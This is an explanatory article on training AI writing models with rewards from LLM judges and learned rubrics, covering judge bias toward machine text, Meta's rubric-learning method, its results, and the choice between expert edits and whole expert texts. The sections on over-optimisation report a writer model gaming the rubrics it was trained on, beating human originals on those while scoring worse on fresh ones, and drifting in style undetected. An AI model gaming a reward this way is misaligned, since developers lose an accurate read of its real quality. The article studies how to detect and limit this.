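Even mild pressure does harm if the score ranks worse texts higher. In a small experiment in 2026, a blogger had an LLM write five versions of a paragraph and an LLM judge choose the best, which applies only 0.81 nats of pressure. The blogger found the winner worse than the original paragraph. In a larger blind comparison of human-written paragraphs and LLM rewrites, the blogger preferred the human version 90% of the time and the judge did so 5% of the time. This is one person's taste, and some of the human paragraphs were familiar, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

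Meta found a similar bias in newer judges and developed a training method to correct it. A September 2026 post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*, announced the work, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave the details in October. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from a published computer science paper and had an LLM write a replacement of about the same length. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared the replacements with the originals, they preferred the LLM's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which LLM wrote it and which model judged it.

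Grading by rubric, a written list of criteria, made the bias worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the rubrics for each section, the replacement won every time. Li and colleagues explain that their own method's early rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A replacement that crammed in the whole paper therefore scored well, while the author lost marks for deliberate omissions.

#### Learning the criteria

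The researchers kept the rubrics but changed how an LLM writes them. The LLM follows an instruction about what to consider when it drafts a rubric for a new task. A second LLM looks at cases where the expert's text lost and revises the instruction so that expert text scores higher. The instruction has a maximum length, which keeps it from growing into another long checklist.

On five papers held out from this process, the experts went from scoring an average of 4.2 points below the LLM to 2.76 points above it. The learned rubrics reward economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. No one edited or labelled text for this method, which assumes that the expert's text is better.

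One check suggests that such rubrics do more than detect human prose. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, there would be little reason for the lead to grow with the quality of the writing.

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B on three tasks. GPT-5.6 used the rubrics to assign the scores below, on a scale where the human originals are set at 10.

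| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The researchers attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the LLM that graded texts during training, which may not have been good enough to detect the difference. A simpler reason may be that the writer received only the article's title and the section heading, and a rubric can't supply facts the writer lacks.

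In blind comparisons, readers preferred the trained writer to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on papers and 19 to 1 on stories. Those margins are too large to be luck, but the readers were the researchers themselves, who knew the untrained model's typical faults and could have recognised its work. They also didn't compare the trained writer with the human originals or with stronger models. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments are the human evidence behind a claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that the team had "solved the AI slop problem".

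#### Over-optimisation between rounds

After each round of training, the team learned new rubrics for papers that targeted the faults the writing model still had. They trained on the first two sets of rubrics and kept the third for testing. Judging by the scores, one set wasn't enough.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
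| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the writer beat the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on. It got much worse on the second set of rubrics and didn't improve on the third. The scores on the first set alone would have made the training look like a great success. The second round reversed the decline, and the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the unused rubrics is the best automatic evidence of a real gain.

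The story-writing model's style drifted in a way that its rubric did not detect. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and it wrote about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. When the researchers added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

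### Edits or whole expert texts?

A reward can be based on an expert's edits to an LLM's draft, which show what the expert would change, or on whole texts by experts, which show what they would have written instead. Each source has advantages.

Edits give a reward model a cleaner signal, and they also target faults that LLMs have. For example, LAMP's writers often broke up overlong sentences, so a score learned from their edits might have dropped when Meta's story writer doubled its sentence length. Experts can also edit text for which no reference answer exists, such as a private letter or a company's internal report.

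But expert edits reflect problems in the drafts the experts saw. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, and Meta's results suggest that a single round can be enough to make a fixed set of criteria misleading. A reward based on edits would then need new edits. At LAMP's rates, another 1,000 edited paragraphs would cost about $4,000, which is affordable, but the original corpus took two and a half months.

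An expert text can be reused after each round of training. The improved LLM writes a new replacement for it, and comparing the two shows what the LLM's writing still lacks, without any new human work. Whole texts also contain decisions that edits rarely capture, such as what to leave out of an introduction or how to sustain a voice in a story.

Written criteria can end up detecting machine prose instead of judging quality, a shortcut that spoiled StoryAlign's early attempts to pair human stories with LLM ones. Meta instructs its optimiser to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will. A person can at least read the criteria and remove a bad one, which is impossible with WQRM's single number.

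The quality of the experts also matters, as the weaker papers' small lead shows. Another problem is that an LLM may reproduce a famous text it was trained on. Meta therefore chose lesser-known stories and articles, and dropped those that the model could partly reproduce. Edits of newly generated drafts avoid this problem.

A developer could also use both sources, training a writing model on rubrics from whole texts and keeping WQRM only as an independent check. If the rubric score kept rising while WQRM's score fell, the developer would have reason to stop and ask expert readers. WQRM would be more useful as a check than as a second reward, because a model that never trains on a score cannot learn to exploit that score's weaknesses.
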